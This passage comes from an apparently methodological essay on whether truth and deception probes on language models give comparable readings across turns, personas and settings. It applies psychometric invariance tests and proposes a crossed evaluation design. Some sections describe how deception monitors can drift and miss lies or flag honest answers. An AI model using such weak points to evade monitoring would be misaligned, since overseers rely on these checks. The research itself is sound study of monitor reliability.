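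| Impulsivity | +0.64 | +0.30 | +2.96 | +2.74 |

Readings over the ordinary responses drifted significantly in 28 of the 32 combinations of model and state. The biggest change came between the first two turns, and without the first turn the average drift in focus was no longer significant. For three of the four states, the probe and the model's own rating moved in opposite directions, so at least one of them must be a poor measure of how the state changed. The drift alone doesn't show which.

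Martorell and Bianchi checked whether the probes still worked inside the conversations. They told the models to reply in, for example, the happiest or saddest way possible, then removed the instruction and scored the reply. The happier, more interested, more focused or more impulsive reply scored higher in all 32 combinations, and the difference was significant in 31. On average, the gap for interest fell from 3.2 standard deviations at turn 1 to 2.4 at later turns, and the gap for impulsivity fell from 2.5 to 1.9. If the replies were equally expressive at every turn, the loading fell by about a quarter, a modest failure of metric invariance. The models may also have followed the instruction less strongly later in the conversation.

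The median shift after a question was 3.1 standard deviations, much larger than the drift over ten turns. Martorell and Bianchi describe this as a displacement of the probed state, but the length question produced the same median shift and nearly the same shift for each state. A question about length seems unlikely to lower a model's interest by five standard deviations. More plausibly, a request for a single number changes the activations in ways that affect the probes but have little to do with mood.

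That change involves more than a new zero point, because the median correlation between readings at the rating answer and those at the next ordinary reply was only 0.12, compared with 0.50 between the starts of two consecutive ordinary replies. The readings after a question also varied only about a fifth as much. They are still informative, because they predicted the model's rating considerably better than the readings before the question did, and steering along the probes changed the rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 cases. But the researchers acknowledge that a probe at that token may partly detect the number the model is about to give.

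These figures shouldn't be applied directly to truth probes. A conversation about burnout may correctly lower a wellbeing reading, and each turn contains a different response, so part of the drift could come from the content. With a truth probe, a researcher can insert the same sentence at turn 1 and turn 40 and check both readings against a known label. The models also had to rate themselves with a single digit, which is a stranger request than a factual question.

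The risk that a question will change the reading also applies to truth and deception probes, because several methods add a question before reading the probe. Lampinen and colleagues add a factual question, and the contrast score for deception adds one about honesty. Both use the difference between two answers, which cancels any shift the answers share, but a monitor that scores single answers can't cancel the shift this way. If its developer set the threshold using ordinary replies, a shift of three standard deviations after a follow-up question could make the monitor flag nearly every honest answer or miss almost every lie, depending on the shift's direction.

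## Objections to treating activations as indicators of a latent variable

Tests of invariance assume that a set of readings are all effects of one hidden quantity, such as a model's belief that a statement is true. This is a strong assumption about a neural network, and there are good reasons to doubt it. A researcher who can inspect a model and alter its activations may also have little need for methods designed for people filling in questionnaires.

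### There may be no single variable to measure

A language model can learn to predict text without storing one number for how true each statement is. It might handle geography, arithmetic and a character's opinions in different ways. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes in early layers mostly capture whether a sentence is affirmative or negated, and that a direction separating true from false sentences of both kinds becomes dominant only in the middle layers. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe to separate false claims that a historical figure would have accepted from false claims the figure would have rejected. Its direction was nearly orthogonal to that of their truth probe, so truth and a character's endorsement seem to be separate variables.

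Researchers have fitted factor models to language models' answers to personality questionnaires, with mostly discouraging results. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave three models a 50-item questionnaire. Some of its items are reverse-keyed, so a person who agrees with "I am extraverted" should disagree with "I am introverted". They put both kinds of item on a common scale and subtracted one average from the other. A consistent respondent scores about 0, and someone who strongly agrees with everything scores 4. A sample of about a million people averaged close to 0, but GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5. The models also answered a second questionnaire under various personas, and no model's answers reproduced the five-factor structure of human answers.

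Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, collected about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models and compared them with answers from 365 people. The standard six-factor model fit the human answers only moderately well. For GPT-3.5 it gave impossible correlations above 1 between factors, and for GPT-4 it did not converge. In an exploratory analysis, the first factor for these two models consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible.

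Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, explain why reverse-keyed items behave this way. With one letter changed, their equation for respondent i's answer to item j is

x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + c_i + ε_ij

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, k is +1 for ordinary items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones, and c is response bias, a tendency to favour one end of the scale whatever the item says. A stronger trait raises answers to ordinary items and lowers answers to reverse-keyed ones, whereas a higher c raises both. The covariance across respondents between their average answers to ordinary and reverse-keyed items is therefore the variance of c minus the variance of θ. Across five traits, the correlation between these averages was between −0.69 and −0.82 for 20,993 people, but between +0.61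 and +0.81 for 56 language models. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people.

Further work suggests that the questionnaires measure something other than the intended traits. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single component explained 47.1% of the variance in the scores. This component was related partly to how readily a model attributes experiences to itself and partly to how socially desirable an answer is. An apparent match with human factors can also be an accident. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) describes one questionnaire on which 10 of 37 models matched the human factors no better than shuffled items would, even at levels of similarity that researchers conventionally accept as a match.

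Questionnaires designed for humans may be the wrong tool, so *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) used items about things language models do, such as refusing too often or adding disclaimers. The items yielded five reliable factors that replicated well. But the models' scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their behaviour, although human raters and AI judges agreed with each other at 0.51. This suggests that a stable factor in models' self-reports need not be a factor in their behaviour.

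These failures don't show that probes would fail too. Peereboom and colleagues' 400 "respondents" were one model sampled repeatedly at different levels of randomness, so there may have been no differences in personality to find. A probe study can use a mix of statements that the researcher knows to be true or false, so there is a difference to find. Questionnaires also measure only a model's output, and its activations may contain structure that the output doesn't show.

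*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) offers some evidence for this. Hsu, Chou and Chen showed models a student's answers to one questionnaire and asked for the same student's answers to six others. They compared the correlations among 16 subscales with those in the real answers of 272 students. A slope of 1 in this comparison means the correlations are equally strong. For the smallest model, Qwen 0.5B, the slope was 0.52 for its answers but 1.47 for the predictions of a probe on its activations. Part of that gap comes from the probe, because a control with synthetic data showed that this kind of probing inflates slopes. But shuffling the activations of Llama 8B cut its probe's slope from 1.70 to 0.25, so the activations did contain information about individual students.

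Factor analysis can reveal when the assumption of a single latent variable is wrong. Peereboom and colleagues couldn't run a multigroup invariance test on people and models because the expected factor structure didn't hold in each group, which is the kind of problem a configural test should detect. A researcher with four or more truth probes can run the same test and might get the same result.

### Agreement among probes may come from the method

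The four probes were probably trained on activations from the same layer, using similar simple facts and the same fitting procedure. Even if they pass, they might agree because they all respond to the same irrelevant feature. Psychometricians call this shared method variance.

A factor model can't detect a shared error that affects all the probes equally. If each probe's readings have a variance of 1 and a loading of 0.6 on belief, belief gives any two probes a covariance of 0.36. Suppose a shared error adds 0.30 to every covariance, making it 0.66. A one-factor model with loadings of about 0.81 reproduces these covariances exactly, so the researcher overestimates how well the probes measure belief.

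Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured shared errors between probes on different models. They gave the same claims to 15 models and counted how often two probes both accepted a false one. If the probes accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ (rho), the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

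Two probes that each accept 10% of false claims would both accept 1% of them if their errors were independent. The correlation between probes' errors averaged 0.28, which would raise that figure to 3.5%. Errors in the models' text answers had a correlation of 0.25, so reading activations did not make the errors more independent. Errors are presumably even more correlated between probes that read the same activations in one model.

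In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix as a check for this problem. The researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and compares all the correlations. In the invented example below, the traits are truth and positive sentiment. One method is a probe and the other is behaviour, such as whether the model relies on a statement in a later answer (for truth) or how warmly it continues the text (for sentiment).

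| | Truth, probe | Sentiment, probe | Truth, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, probe | 0.55 | | |
| Truth, behaviour | 0.30 | 0.10 | |
| Sentiment, behaviour | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The two measures of truth correlate at 0.30 and the two measures of sentiment at 0.35. These values should be the highest in the table, but the truth and sentiment probes correlate at 0.55. The behavioural measures of truth and sentiment are nearly uncorrelated (0.15), so most of the 0.55 probably comes from the probes' shared method. The check works only if the methods differ, and logistic regression and the difference of means, applied to the same layer, would hardly count as different methods.

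Martorell and Bianchi came close to building such a matrix, although they don't describe it that way. They measured wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity both with probes and by asking the model for a rating. Ratings of different states correlated with one another at 0.23 on average. When the probe was read before the question, its association with the rating of the same state averaged only 0.02 to 0.11. When it was read after the question, the average rose to between 0.09 and 0.33, but the rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state, and chance would give about 8. In LLaMA 8B, the wellbeing rating was associated far more strongly with the interest probe (0.77) than with the wellbeing probe (0.10).

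These results favor the probes over the ratings. The probes' readings for different states were only weakly correlated on average, so a large shared error seems unlikely. The matrix alone doesn't show whether the probes or the ratings caused the poor match between them. Martorell and Bianchi blame the ratings, relying on separate evidence that the probes could both detect and change the tone of a response.

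Shared method is a common problem in AI evaluation. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's reasoning to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Some benchmarks with the same format ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. When scored by accuracy, BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, agreed more with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. Contreras measured the same tendencies using direct statements and short scenarios, and the two resulting rankings of models were unrelated (average correlation −0.07).

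There is already some evidence that shared method doesn't explain all the agreement between deception probes. Natarajan and colleagues built their probes for different types of deception from the same layer, facts and algorithm. If method explained all the agreement, their control probes for joking and role-play should have correlated with the deception probes as strongly as the deception probes did with one another, but the controls formed a separate group. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes a related test, in which a measure of one construct should predict outcomes related to that construct better than outcomes related to another. A truth probe should therefore predict whether an answer is correct better than whether it follows instructions, and many of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested would fail to do so.

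A matrix from turn 1 isn't enough to support a comparison with turn 40, because a long conversation may shift something that all the probes pick up from their shared layer. The researcher needs to use the second method at both turns.

### A good fit doesn't determine what the factor is

Even without shared errors, a factor model doesn't fix the value of the factor for each statement. With four probes, each statement has four readings but five unknowns (the factor and the four residuals), so many sets of values satisfy the model equally well. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) traces this problem to Wilson's review of Charles Spearman's 1927 book on general intelligence. Wilson pointed out that more than one variable could serve as Spearman's factor.

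The problem is worse when the readings predict the factor poorly. Louis Guttman showed that two variables that both satisfy the model can have a correlation as low as 2R² − 1, where R² is the share of the factor's variance that the best linear combination of readings explains. The table assumes that all the probes have the same standardised loading and independent errors.

| Number of probes | Loading | R² | Lowest possible correlation |
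|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| 40 | 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

With four weak probes, two almost unrelated variables could each serve as the factor in the same model. Some statisticians consider this ordinary uncertainty about an unobserved quantity, while others think it means that the model never defined the quantity. Peeters shows that the indeterminacy disappears as the number of indicators grows without limit, and concludes that factor models suit data with very many variables better than they suit traditional surveys. This helps with probes, since a researcher can train hundreds of them with little compute. But the result requires indicators that fit the model. If hundreds of probes shared an error, they would precisely determine a mixture of belief and that error.

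Adding more probes can't establish what the factor means, either. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) gives an example with a target property T and a nuisance N, each equal to 0 or 1. One score is T and the other is T + αN, with α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, the second score is 0 or 0.5 when T is absent and 1 or 1.5 when it is present. Both scores identify T perfectly, so accuracy can't distinguish them. Now suppose that N is 1 when the current persona would agree with a statement, and that the share of such statements rises from 20% at turn 1 to 80% at turn 40. The average of the second score rises by 0.3, although T hasn't changed.

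Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in 2004 that validity is causal. As Peereboom and colleagues summarise their view, a test is valid if the trait exists and changes in it cause changes in the responses. Correlations alone can't establish this, and psychologists have to rely largely on theory because they can't observe the trait or adjust it directly.

Probe researchers are in a stronger position because they can choose statements whose truth they know and give a model evidence that ought to change its belief. When Schouten and colleagues added a relevant premise, readings moved in the right direction, which suggests that something like belief is one cause of the reading. Adding random characters moved some readings about as much, so belief isn't the only cause. Even a probe that passed Borsboom's test would not necessarily be invariant, because belief could affect the reading at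 both an earlier turn and turn 40, but only half as much at turn 40.

### Whether comparisons require invariance

Some methodologists think that requiring invariance is a mistake. In *Why Full, Partial, or Approximate Measurement Invariance Are Not a Prerequisite for Meaningful and Valid Group Comparisons*, Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023) object to how researchers treat items that behave differently between groups. Researchers usually drop these items or give them separate intercepts in each group, so that they no longer affect the comparison of averages. But the difference on those items may be part of the construct. Researchers could instead decide in advance which items define the construct and compare averages over all of them.

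This criticism applies well to the chakra conversation that Lampinen and colleagues studied. Suppose a developer scores eight false general claims and two false claims about chakras before and after such a conversation. The readings for the chakra claims rise by 3 and the others don't move. A partial-invariance model can fit this by giving the two chakra claims new intercepts, with no change in estimated average belief. The plain average over all ten claims rises by 0.6. If the conversation persuaded the language model about chakras, the partial-invariance estimate leaves out the only items that showed it. But the plain average depends on the share of claims about chakras, since it would have risen by 1.5 if they had made up half the set, and it doesn't show whether belief or the measure changed.

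Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes*, defend international comparisons of values that fail the standard invariance tests. They argue partly that scales with fixed ends can produce non-invariance. If nearly everyone in a country chooses the top answer, responses vary little, and the correlations between items shrink even if the items work as intended. Raw probe scores have no fixed ends, so this argument doesn't excuse a failure when the tests use raw scores. It could explain a failure if the researcher first converts the scores to probabilities, which compresses the differences among very high scores and among very low ones.

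They also argue that a national average is good enough if it has the expected relationship with outside variables such as a country's level of democracy. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) reply in *Why Measurement Invariance Is Important in Comparative Research* that such relationships don't rule out bias. An example with probes supports their reply. Suppose the average belief in four contexts is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the contexts add offsets of 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the probe's readings. The average readings are then 1, 3, 5 and 7. They correlate perfectly with belief, and so correlate with any outside variable exactly as belief does, but every difference between contexts is twice as large as it should be.

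In *Position*, Sühr and colleagues call invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* says only that invariance "may need to be established" for comparisons between systematically varied prompts.

For probes, the critics of invariance are right that a failed test doesn't make every comparison worthless, and that removing the items that fail can hide a real change. Their alternatives work best for describing how a fixed set of scores differs between groups. A reviewer who wants to know whether a model has become less sure of an answer needs to attribute the difference in scores to belief, so it matters whether the intercept moved.

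### Changing activations directly

Psychologists infer latent variables partly because they can't adjust them directly. With an open-weight model, a researcher can add a vector to the activations, delete a direction or copy activations from one run into another, then observe what the model does. These experiments may seem to make factor analysis redundant.

Interventions can provide evidence about whether the model uses a direction, which correlations can't establish. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) warns that probes may pick up statistical regularities in the activations that the model doesn't use. It tested existing deception probes on honest text with the surface features of deception, and they often raised false alarms on harmless sarcasm and recitation. If changing a direction alters the model's behaviour in the expected way, the direction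 is more likely to play a part in the computation.

Steering experiments still need controls. Martorell and Bianchi found that steering along their probes usually changed the model's rating as expected. But when they also tried 20 random directions of the same length in two small models, only four of the eight probe effects were larger than every random effect. Hsu and colleagues steered Llama 8B along directions for different psychological traits. With one method of finding the directions, the pattern of effects across traits resembled the correlations between those traits in humans (r = 0.28, p = 0.009), but with another method the resemblance was not statistically significant (r = 0.14, p = 0.22). They also point out that steering along a direction can affect responses even if the model didn't use that direction to produce its original answers.

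Steering leaves the comparison between contexts open for a simple reason. If a researcher adds a vector v to the activation h at the probe's own layer, the new reading is

w·(h + v) + b = s + w·v

The reading rises by w·v in every context, and would do so even if the model encoded belief half as strongly at turn 40. The rise therefore gives no evidence about whether the loading is the same across contexts.

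The change in behaviour is more informative, but behaviour is also an indicator, and its loading and intercept can change, so the effects may not be comparable across contexts. Suppose the same push makes the model 20 percentage points more likely to defend a claim at turn 1 but only 5 points more likely at turn 40. The direction may have less effect on the model's belief late in the conversation. Or, after a long argument, the model may stick to its position so firmly that its belief hardly affects what it defends.

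Interventions can help explain a shift in the zero point. If every reading at turn 40 is three points higher, the researcher could subtract three points along the probe's direction and see whether the model treats the claims differently. A clear change would suggest that the shift had affected how the model treated them, while no change would suggest that it was irrelevant to belief, unless later layers had compensated for the subtraction.

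Borsboom's definition requires a different experiment, in which researchers change the model's belief and observe the probe's reading. They could edit a fact in the model's weights, or supply the same convincing evidence at turn 1 and turn 40, and compare how much the readings change. Equal changes would be evidence for metric invariance if the intervention changed the belief equally at both turns. This assumption resembles the one behind anchor items, and it may be false, since a model that has spent forty turns defending a claim might give new evidence less weight. The validity-guided workflow therefore lists evidence from interventions and evidence of invariance as separate requirements.

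## Evidence that would justify comparing readings across contexts

Finding the most doubtful of twenty answers in one conversation requires much less evidence than comparing an answer at turn 1 with one at turn 40. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, describes a tradition in test theory, begun by Messick and refined by Kane, in which researchers ask whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score. Freiesleben objects that this approach offers little help in defining a complex construct. A researcher who applies it to probes must therefore decide separately whether the target is default belief or current belief.

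### What each use requires

The table pairs five uses of probe readings with the evidence each needs. The margin is the largest change the researcher has decided in advance to tolerate.

| Use of the readings | What must hold | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking statements within one context | Higher readings go with more of the construct in that context | False statements score as high as true ones, or the ranking follows another variable when it disagrees with truth |
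| Comparing the gap between true and false statements across contexts | Metric invariance | The gap between true and false anchor items changes by more than the margin |
| Comparing average readings across contexts | Scalar invariance | Anchor items move up or down by more than the margin, on any topic of interest |
| Using one alarm threshold in every context | Scalar invariance and a similar residual spread | The same statements set off the alarm at clearly different rates |
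| Drawing the same conclusion from one alarm in every context | Scalar invariance, equal reliability and equal average belief | Responses with the same score are lies much more often in one context |

A change in the probe's readings on the anchor items counts against the probe only if what it is meant to measure in the model stayed the same on those items. The first use doesn't require anything to be equal across contexts, so a probe that fails every other row can still help a reviewer decide which answers to check first.

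For the last row, Sočan suggests two further tests once scalar invariance holds. The researcher first constrains omega, the reliability coefficient, to be equal across groups, then does the same for the latent means. With only two groups, the researcher can replace the first test with a bootstrap confidence interval for the difference in omega. If either equality fails, a developer can still use the alarm, but has to estimate how often an alarm is correct separately for each context.

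### A crossed design

The following design combines methods that earlier studies used separately. The numbers are only suggestions.

1. Generate 40 conversations for each combination of three personas (the ordinary assistant and two characters) and two settings (a test prompt and the format used in deployment). This makes 240 conversations.
2. Pause each conversation after turns 1, 2, 10 and 40. The four lengths, three personas and two settings give 24 contexts.
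3. At every pause, make separate copies of the conversation and add one statement to each copy, using the same true and false statements throughout.
4. Include anchor items on general facts and on the conversation's topic.
5. Label each statement for truth, the persona's belief and compliance with instructions, and record how likely the model found it.
6. Score every statement with at least three frozen probes trained on different data.
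7. On further copies, ask neutral questions to check whether the model's answers have changed.
8. Set aside whole conversations before choosing layers, anchors or margins, and use them only for the final test.

Crossing the factors separates their effects. If only the long conversations had personas, a change at turn 40 could come from the length or the persona. Some of the 40-turn conversations should also cover a dull task such as formatting a spreadsheet, so the researcher can separate the effect of length from the effect of an argument.

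The wording of the statements can also leak the answer. Lampinen and colleagues had a model rewrite each yes-or-no question so that the opposite answer became correct, then filtered the results by hand. A set built this way might contain both "Is the Sun larger than the Earth?" and "Is the Earth larger than the Sun?", so a probe can't succeed by detecting the word "Yes".

### Choosing anchor items

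A good anchor is a statement that the model classifies correctly and consistently outside the conversation, and that the conversation gives no evidence for or against. It should also resemble the disputed claims in subject, wording and difficulty, although a close resemblance makes the argument more likely to affect the anchor too. General facts alone are not enough, as the inverted chakra readings showed.

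One solution is to use anchors at several distances from the dispute. In a conversation about whether chakras can heal, the researcher could include:

- general facts, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum
- undisputed facts about the topic, such as whether the word "chakra" comes from Sanskrit or Latin
- the disputed claims themselves, such as whether chakras store energy

If the readings for Sanskrit and Latin change as much as those for the disputed claims, the probe is probably reacting to the subject matter, since nobody argued about etymology. If only the readings for the disputed claims change, the cause could be persuasion, role-play or a measurement problem specific to those claims, and the researcher needs the belief checks to narrow it down.

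The researcher should choose the anchors using conversations outside the final test, because keeping only the statements that stayed stable in the test conversations would guarantee a favourable result.

### Separating truth from its usual companions

Sturgeon and colleagues provide a useful model for the labels. Their statements cover all four combinations of true or false today and accepted or rejected by the persona, with separate categories for modern facts that a historical figure could not have known. With equal numbers of statements in each combination, a regression can estimate how strongly the probe responds to truth and to the persona's belief.

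The two slopes are harder to estimate when the numbers of statements on which truth and the persona's belief agree and disagree are unequal. Suppose each variable is coded +1 or −1, with half the statements in each class. If the two agree on a share γ of the statements, their correlation is r = 2γ − 1, and the variance of each estimated slope is 1/(1 − r²) times its value if they were uncorrelated. With 90% agreement, r is 0.8, and the researcher needs about 2.8 times as many statements for the same precision.

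A researcher can easily vary compliance by giving half the copies an added instruction to answer falsely. Likelihood is harder to vary because it depends on the model. Correct answers are usually more likely, so the researcher would have to find pairs in which the false answer is more likely.

### Frozen probes with different training data

von Klinski and colleagues note that the biggest difference between the eight earlier probes they tested was the composition of the training data. Three probes trained on simple facts, on forced-opposite answers and on lies in conversation would therefore be a more informative set than three fitted to the same facts with different algorithms. If one probe's readings shift and the others' don't, the shift probably comes from that probe. A fourth probe would let the researcher test whether one factor explains their agreement.

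The researcher should fix the layer, the token and the unit of measurement before the final test. A convenient unit is the residual standard deviation of each probe's readings at turn 1 under the assistant persona. Restandardising in every context would hide the changes the study is meant to detect. Counting tokens backwards from the end is risky when comparing models. Jayabahu points out that the marker before the assistant's turn takes several tokens in Llama and fewer in Gemma, so "three tokens before the answer" refers to different positions in the two models' prompts.

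The statement's position in the conversation should also stay fixed, although it may matter less than expected. Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results did not change significantly when they rescored their statements using the assistant's turn instead of the user's. This makes it less likely that position explains the apparent conflict between their results and those of Lampinen and colleagues.

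### Checking belief with neutral questions

The belief check should be run on a copy of the conversation so that neither the question nor the answer affects later readings. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a method that adds a yes-or-no question to a copy of the context and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The scores range from −1 to 1, and 83.3% of them were above 0.95 in absolute value. A check like this can detect a change of answer but would probably miss a modest loss of confidence.

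The question must not push the model towards an answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the type of reply a user gives to an answer, such as repeating the question or saying the answer was wrong, from any alternative answer the user supplies. Repeating the question almost never corrected an error, but supplying the correct answer often did. Saying "I think that's wrong" without an alternative made answers unstable. A neutral check should therefore avoid challenges and suggested answers. If it has to use yes-or-no questions, it should ask about both the statement and its opposite.

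Using several wordings also helps. Cooney and colleagues trained three versions of their lie detector, which differed only in whether the follow-up question asked about lying, honesty or truthfulness. The versions had median balanced accuracies of 0.82, 0.79 and 0.79, but the best wording varied from model to model.

Neutral questions still measure only the model's stated answers. A model playing a medieval physician will probably answer in character, which reveals the character's belief. To measure default belief, the researcher should question the ordinary assistant outside the conversation. No single check is enough to measure current belief. Tran tracked four supposed measures of confidence across the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, and they often disagreed. Stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when accuracy was flat or rising, while the likelihood of the answer often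 rose on the same turns. The researcher should not use an item as an anchor if neutral questions and a behavioural test give conflicting results for it.

### Holding out conversations and questions

A random split of individual readings would put parts of the same conversation, and the same questions, in both the development data and the final test. Tran's frozen probe shows why this overlap matters. The probe was trained at turn 1 to predict whether an answer was correct, but its score later rose even on answers that stayed wrong. This happened for 79 of 80 questions on Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests that the probe tracked the model's tendency to keep an answer. The pattern also appeared on held-out questions for that model, and results from Llama-3-8B supported it once Tran had cleaned the answers, but it did not hold on held-out questions for four other models.

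Jayabahu warns that a random split doesn't show whether a probe works on new templates. In a stricter test, Jayabahu trained a probe on two of the four templates for the inferred-bit task and tested it on the other two, where the AUROC was 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28. Researchers who want to draw conclusions about new topics or personas should likewise hold out whole topics or personas.

### A regression for the crossed data

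For one probe, let i be the statement, j the conversation and g the context. A suitable model is

s_ijg = a_g + b_g·y_i + c_g·p_ig + d_g·z_ig + e_g·ℓ_ijg + u_j + v_j·y_i + q_i + error

Here y is truth, p is the persona's belief, z is compliance and ℓ is log-likelihood. The context-specific intercept a_g and slope b_g mean the same as in the labelled equation. u_j allows all readings in one conversation to be high or low together, v_j allows the effect of truth to vary between conversations, and q_i allows for a statement that always scores unusually high or low.

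Because the design includes readings from several turns of each conversation, u_j should also be able to change with the turn. Martorell and Bianchi used such a model for their wellbeing and interest probes. It gave each conversation its own starting level and rate of change, and included a term for topics shared by several conversations.

Controlling for likelihood can remove part of what the probe should measure, since a model may assign a statement a high likelihood because it represents the statement as true. The researcher should therefore report b_g with and without the likelihood term.

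To test for differential item functioning, let T be 1 for statements on the conversation's topic and 0 for general facts, and add

(δ_g + η_g·y_i)·T_i

If δ_g changes between contexts, readings for topical statements have shifted up or down relative to those for general statements. If η_g changes, the gap between readings for true and false topical statements has changed relative to the gap for general statements.

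The researcher can also test statements one at a time, but testing 140 statements at the 5% level would produce about seven false positives even if nothing had changed. A rule from health research may help. *Psychometric performance of the Mental Health Implementation Science Tools (mhIST)* marked items for further review if they were non-invariant at more than one site and this affected the factor scores. For a probe, the researcher would review a statement if it was non-invariant in several contexts and this noticeably changed the average.

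### Setting equivalence margins

Finding no significant difference between two contexts doesn't show that they are equivalent, because the study may have been too small to detect a difference. When a difference between reward-trained and instructed models disappeared in better-matched pairs, Jayabahu called the result "a failure to reproduce, not demonstrated equivalence".

To show equivalence, the researcher chooses a margin in advance and checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies within plus or minus that margin. This is the same as rejecting, at the 5% level, both a rise and a fall of at least that size.

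The margin should depend on how the probe will be used. Suppose readings average 2 for true statements and −2 for false ones, the residual standard deviation is 1, and an alarm flags any reading below zero. The alarm then flags 2.3% of true statements. That rate rises to 4.0% if every reading falls by 0.25, or to 3.6% if the slope instead falls from 2 to 1.8. A developer who can accept 4% might set margins of 0.25 for the intercept and 0.2 for the slope. But if both changes happened together, the rate would be 6.1%, so a strict limit of 4% would require smaller margins or a direct test of the false-alarm rate.

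Tran's study illustrates the sample sizes needed. Before two replications, Tran set a 15% threshold for the share of persistent errors that a model corrects when nobody supplies an answer. Every observed rate was below 15%, but it took a later rerun with about 300 errors per model to rule out a true rate of 15% in all but one condition. For example, if a model corrects 6 of 60 errors, the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 20%, but if it corrects 30 of 300, the interval is about 7% to 14%.

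### Counting conversations instead of readings

Statements in one conversation share the same preceding text, so their readings tend to err in the same direction. Suppose 40 conversations each supply 100 readings, with a total variance of 1 after allowing for truth. If differences between conversations account for 10% of the variance, the variance of the overall average is

0.1/40 + 0.9/4,000 = 0.0027

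The standard error of the average is 0.052. Treating all 4,000 readings as independent would give 0.016, less than a third of the correct value. The readings estimate the average about as precisely as 367 independent readings would. Doubling the number of statements in each conversation would reduce the variance by only 4%, while doubling the number of conversations would halve it. Slope estimates lose less precision, because a shift that affects a whole conversation cancels out when its true and false statements are compared.

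A cluster bootstrap handles this by drawing whole conversations at random, with replacement, and repeating the analysis on each new sample. Martorell and Bianchi resampled topics in this way, keeping every turn and using the same sampled topics for all eight models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends reporting the number of clusters and the share of variance between them, and using bias-corrected methods or sensitivity analyses when there are few clusters. If the conclusion is meant to apply to new statements, the researcher should also resample the statements.

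### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher studies 200 forty-turn conversations in which a user argues for homeopathy and the model keeps its ordinary assistant persona. At turns 1 and 40, the researcher scores 100 general statements and 40 statements about homeopathy, half of them true. The residual standard deviation is 1 at both turns, and the alarm goes off when a score is below zero.

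| Statements | Quantity | Turn 1 | Turn 40 | Change (90% interval) | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Intercept, a | 0.00 | 0.10 | +0.10 (0.02 to 0.18) | ±0.25 | Pass |
| General | Slope, b | 2.00 | 1.95 | −0.05 (−0.13 to 0.03) | ±0.20 | Pass |
| Homeopathy | Intercept, a | 0.00 | 1.00 | +1.00 (0.80 to 1.20) | ±0.25 | Fail |
| Homeopathy | Slope, b | 1.80 | 0.50 | −1.30 (−1.50 to −1.10) | ±0.20 | Fail |

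The change in the general intercept is statistically significant but too small to matter for this use. The average for true homeopathy statements fell from 1.8 to 1.5, while the average for false ones rose from −1.8 to 0.5. The alarm therefore catches 96% of false homeopathy claims at turn 1 but only 31% at turn 40. It catches 98% of false general claims at turn 1 and 97% at turn 40.

In the neutral belief check, the model's accuracy on general statements stays at 98%, while its accuracy on homeopathy falls from 95% to 70%. If the probe is meant to measure default belief, the topical result is a failure. If it is meant to measure current belief, the user may have changed the model's belief about homeopathy, so those statements can't serve as anchors. The probe may have correctly registered only that change, or its scale may have changed too.

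The researcher can compare average readings for general facts between turns 1 and 40, within the stated margins, in conversations like these with the assistant persona. The researcher can also use the same alarm threshold at both turns for those facts. Neither use is justified for homeopathy, so the readings can't show how much less sure the model has become about it. Within turn 40, the probe can still rank homeopathy statements, but only moderately well. If the readings are normally distributed, its AUROC for these statements is 0.76, down from 0.99 at turn 1.

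Pooling the statements could have hidden the problem. With ten homeopathy statements instead of 40, the overall intercept would have risen by 0.18 and the overall slope would have fallen by 0.16. Both changes are smaller than the margins, even though the probe would have classified most false homeopathy claims as true.

### The alignment method for many contexts

With 24 contexts, every loading and intercept has 276 pairs to compare. Marsh (2016) notes in *What to do when scalar invariance fails* that tests of invariance usually fail with many groups. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* adds that the common cut-off for CFI may be too strict when there are many groups. Freeing one parameter at a time takes many steps and can lead to the wrong model.

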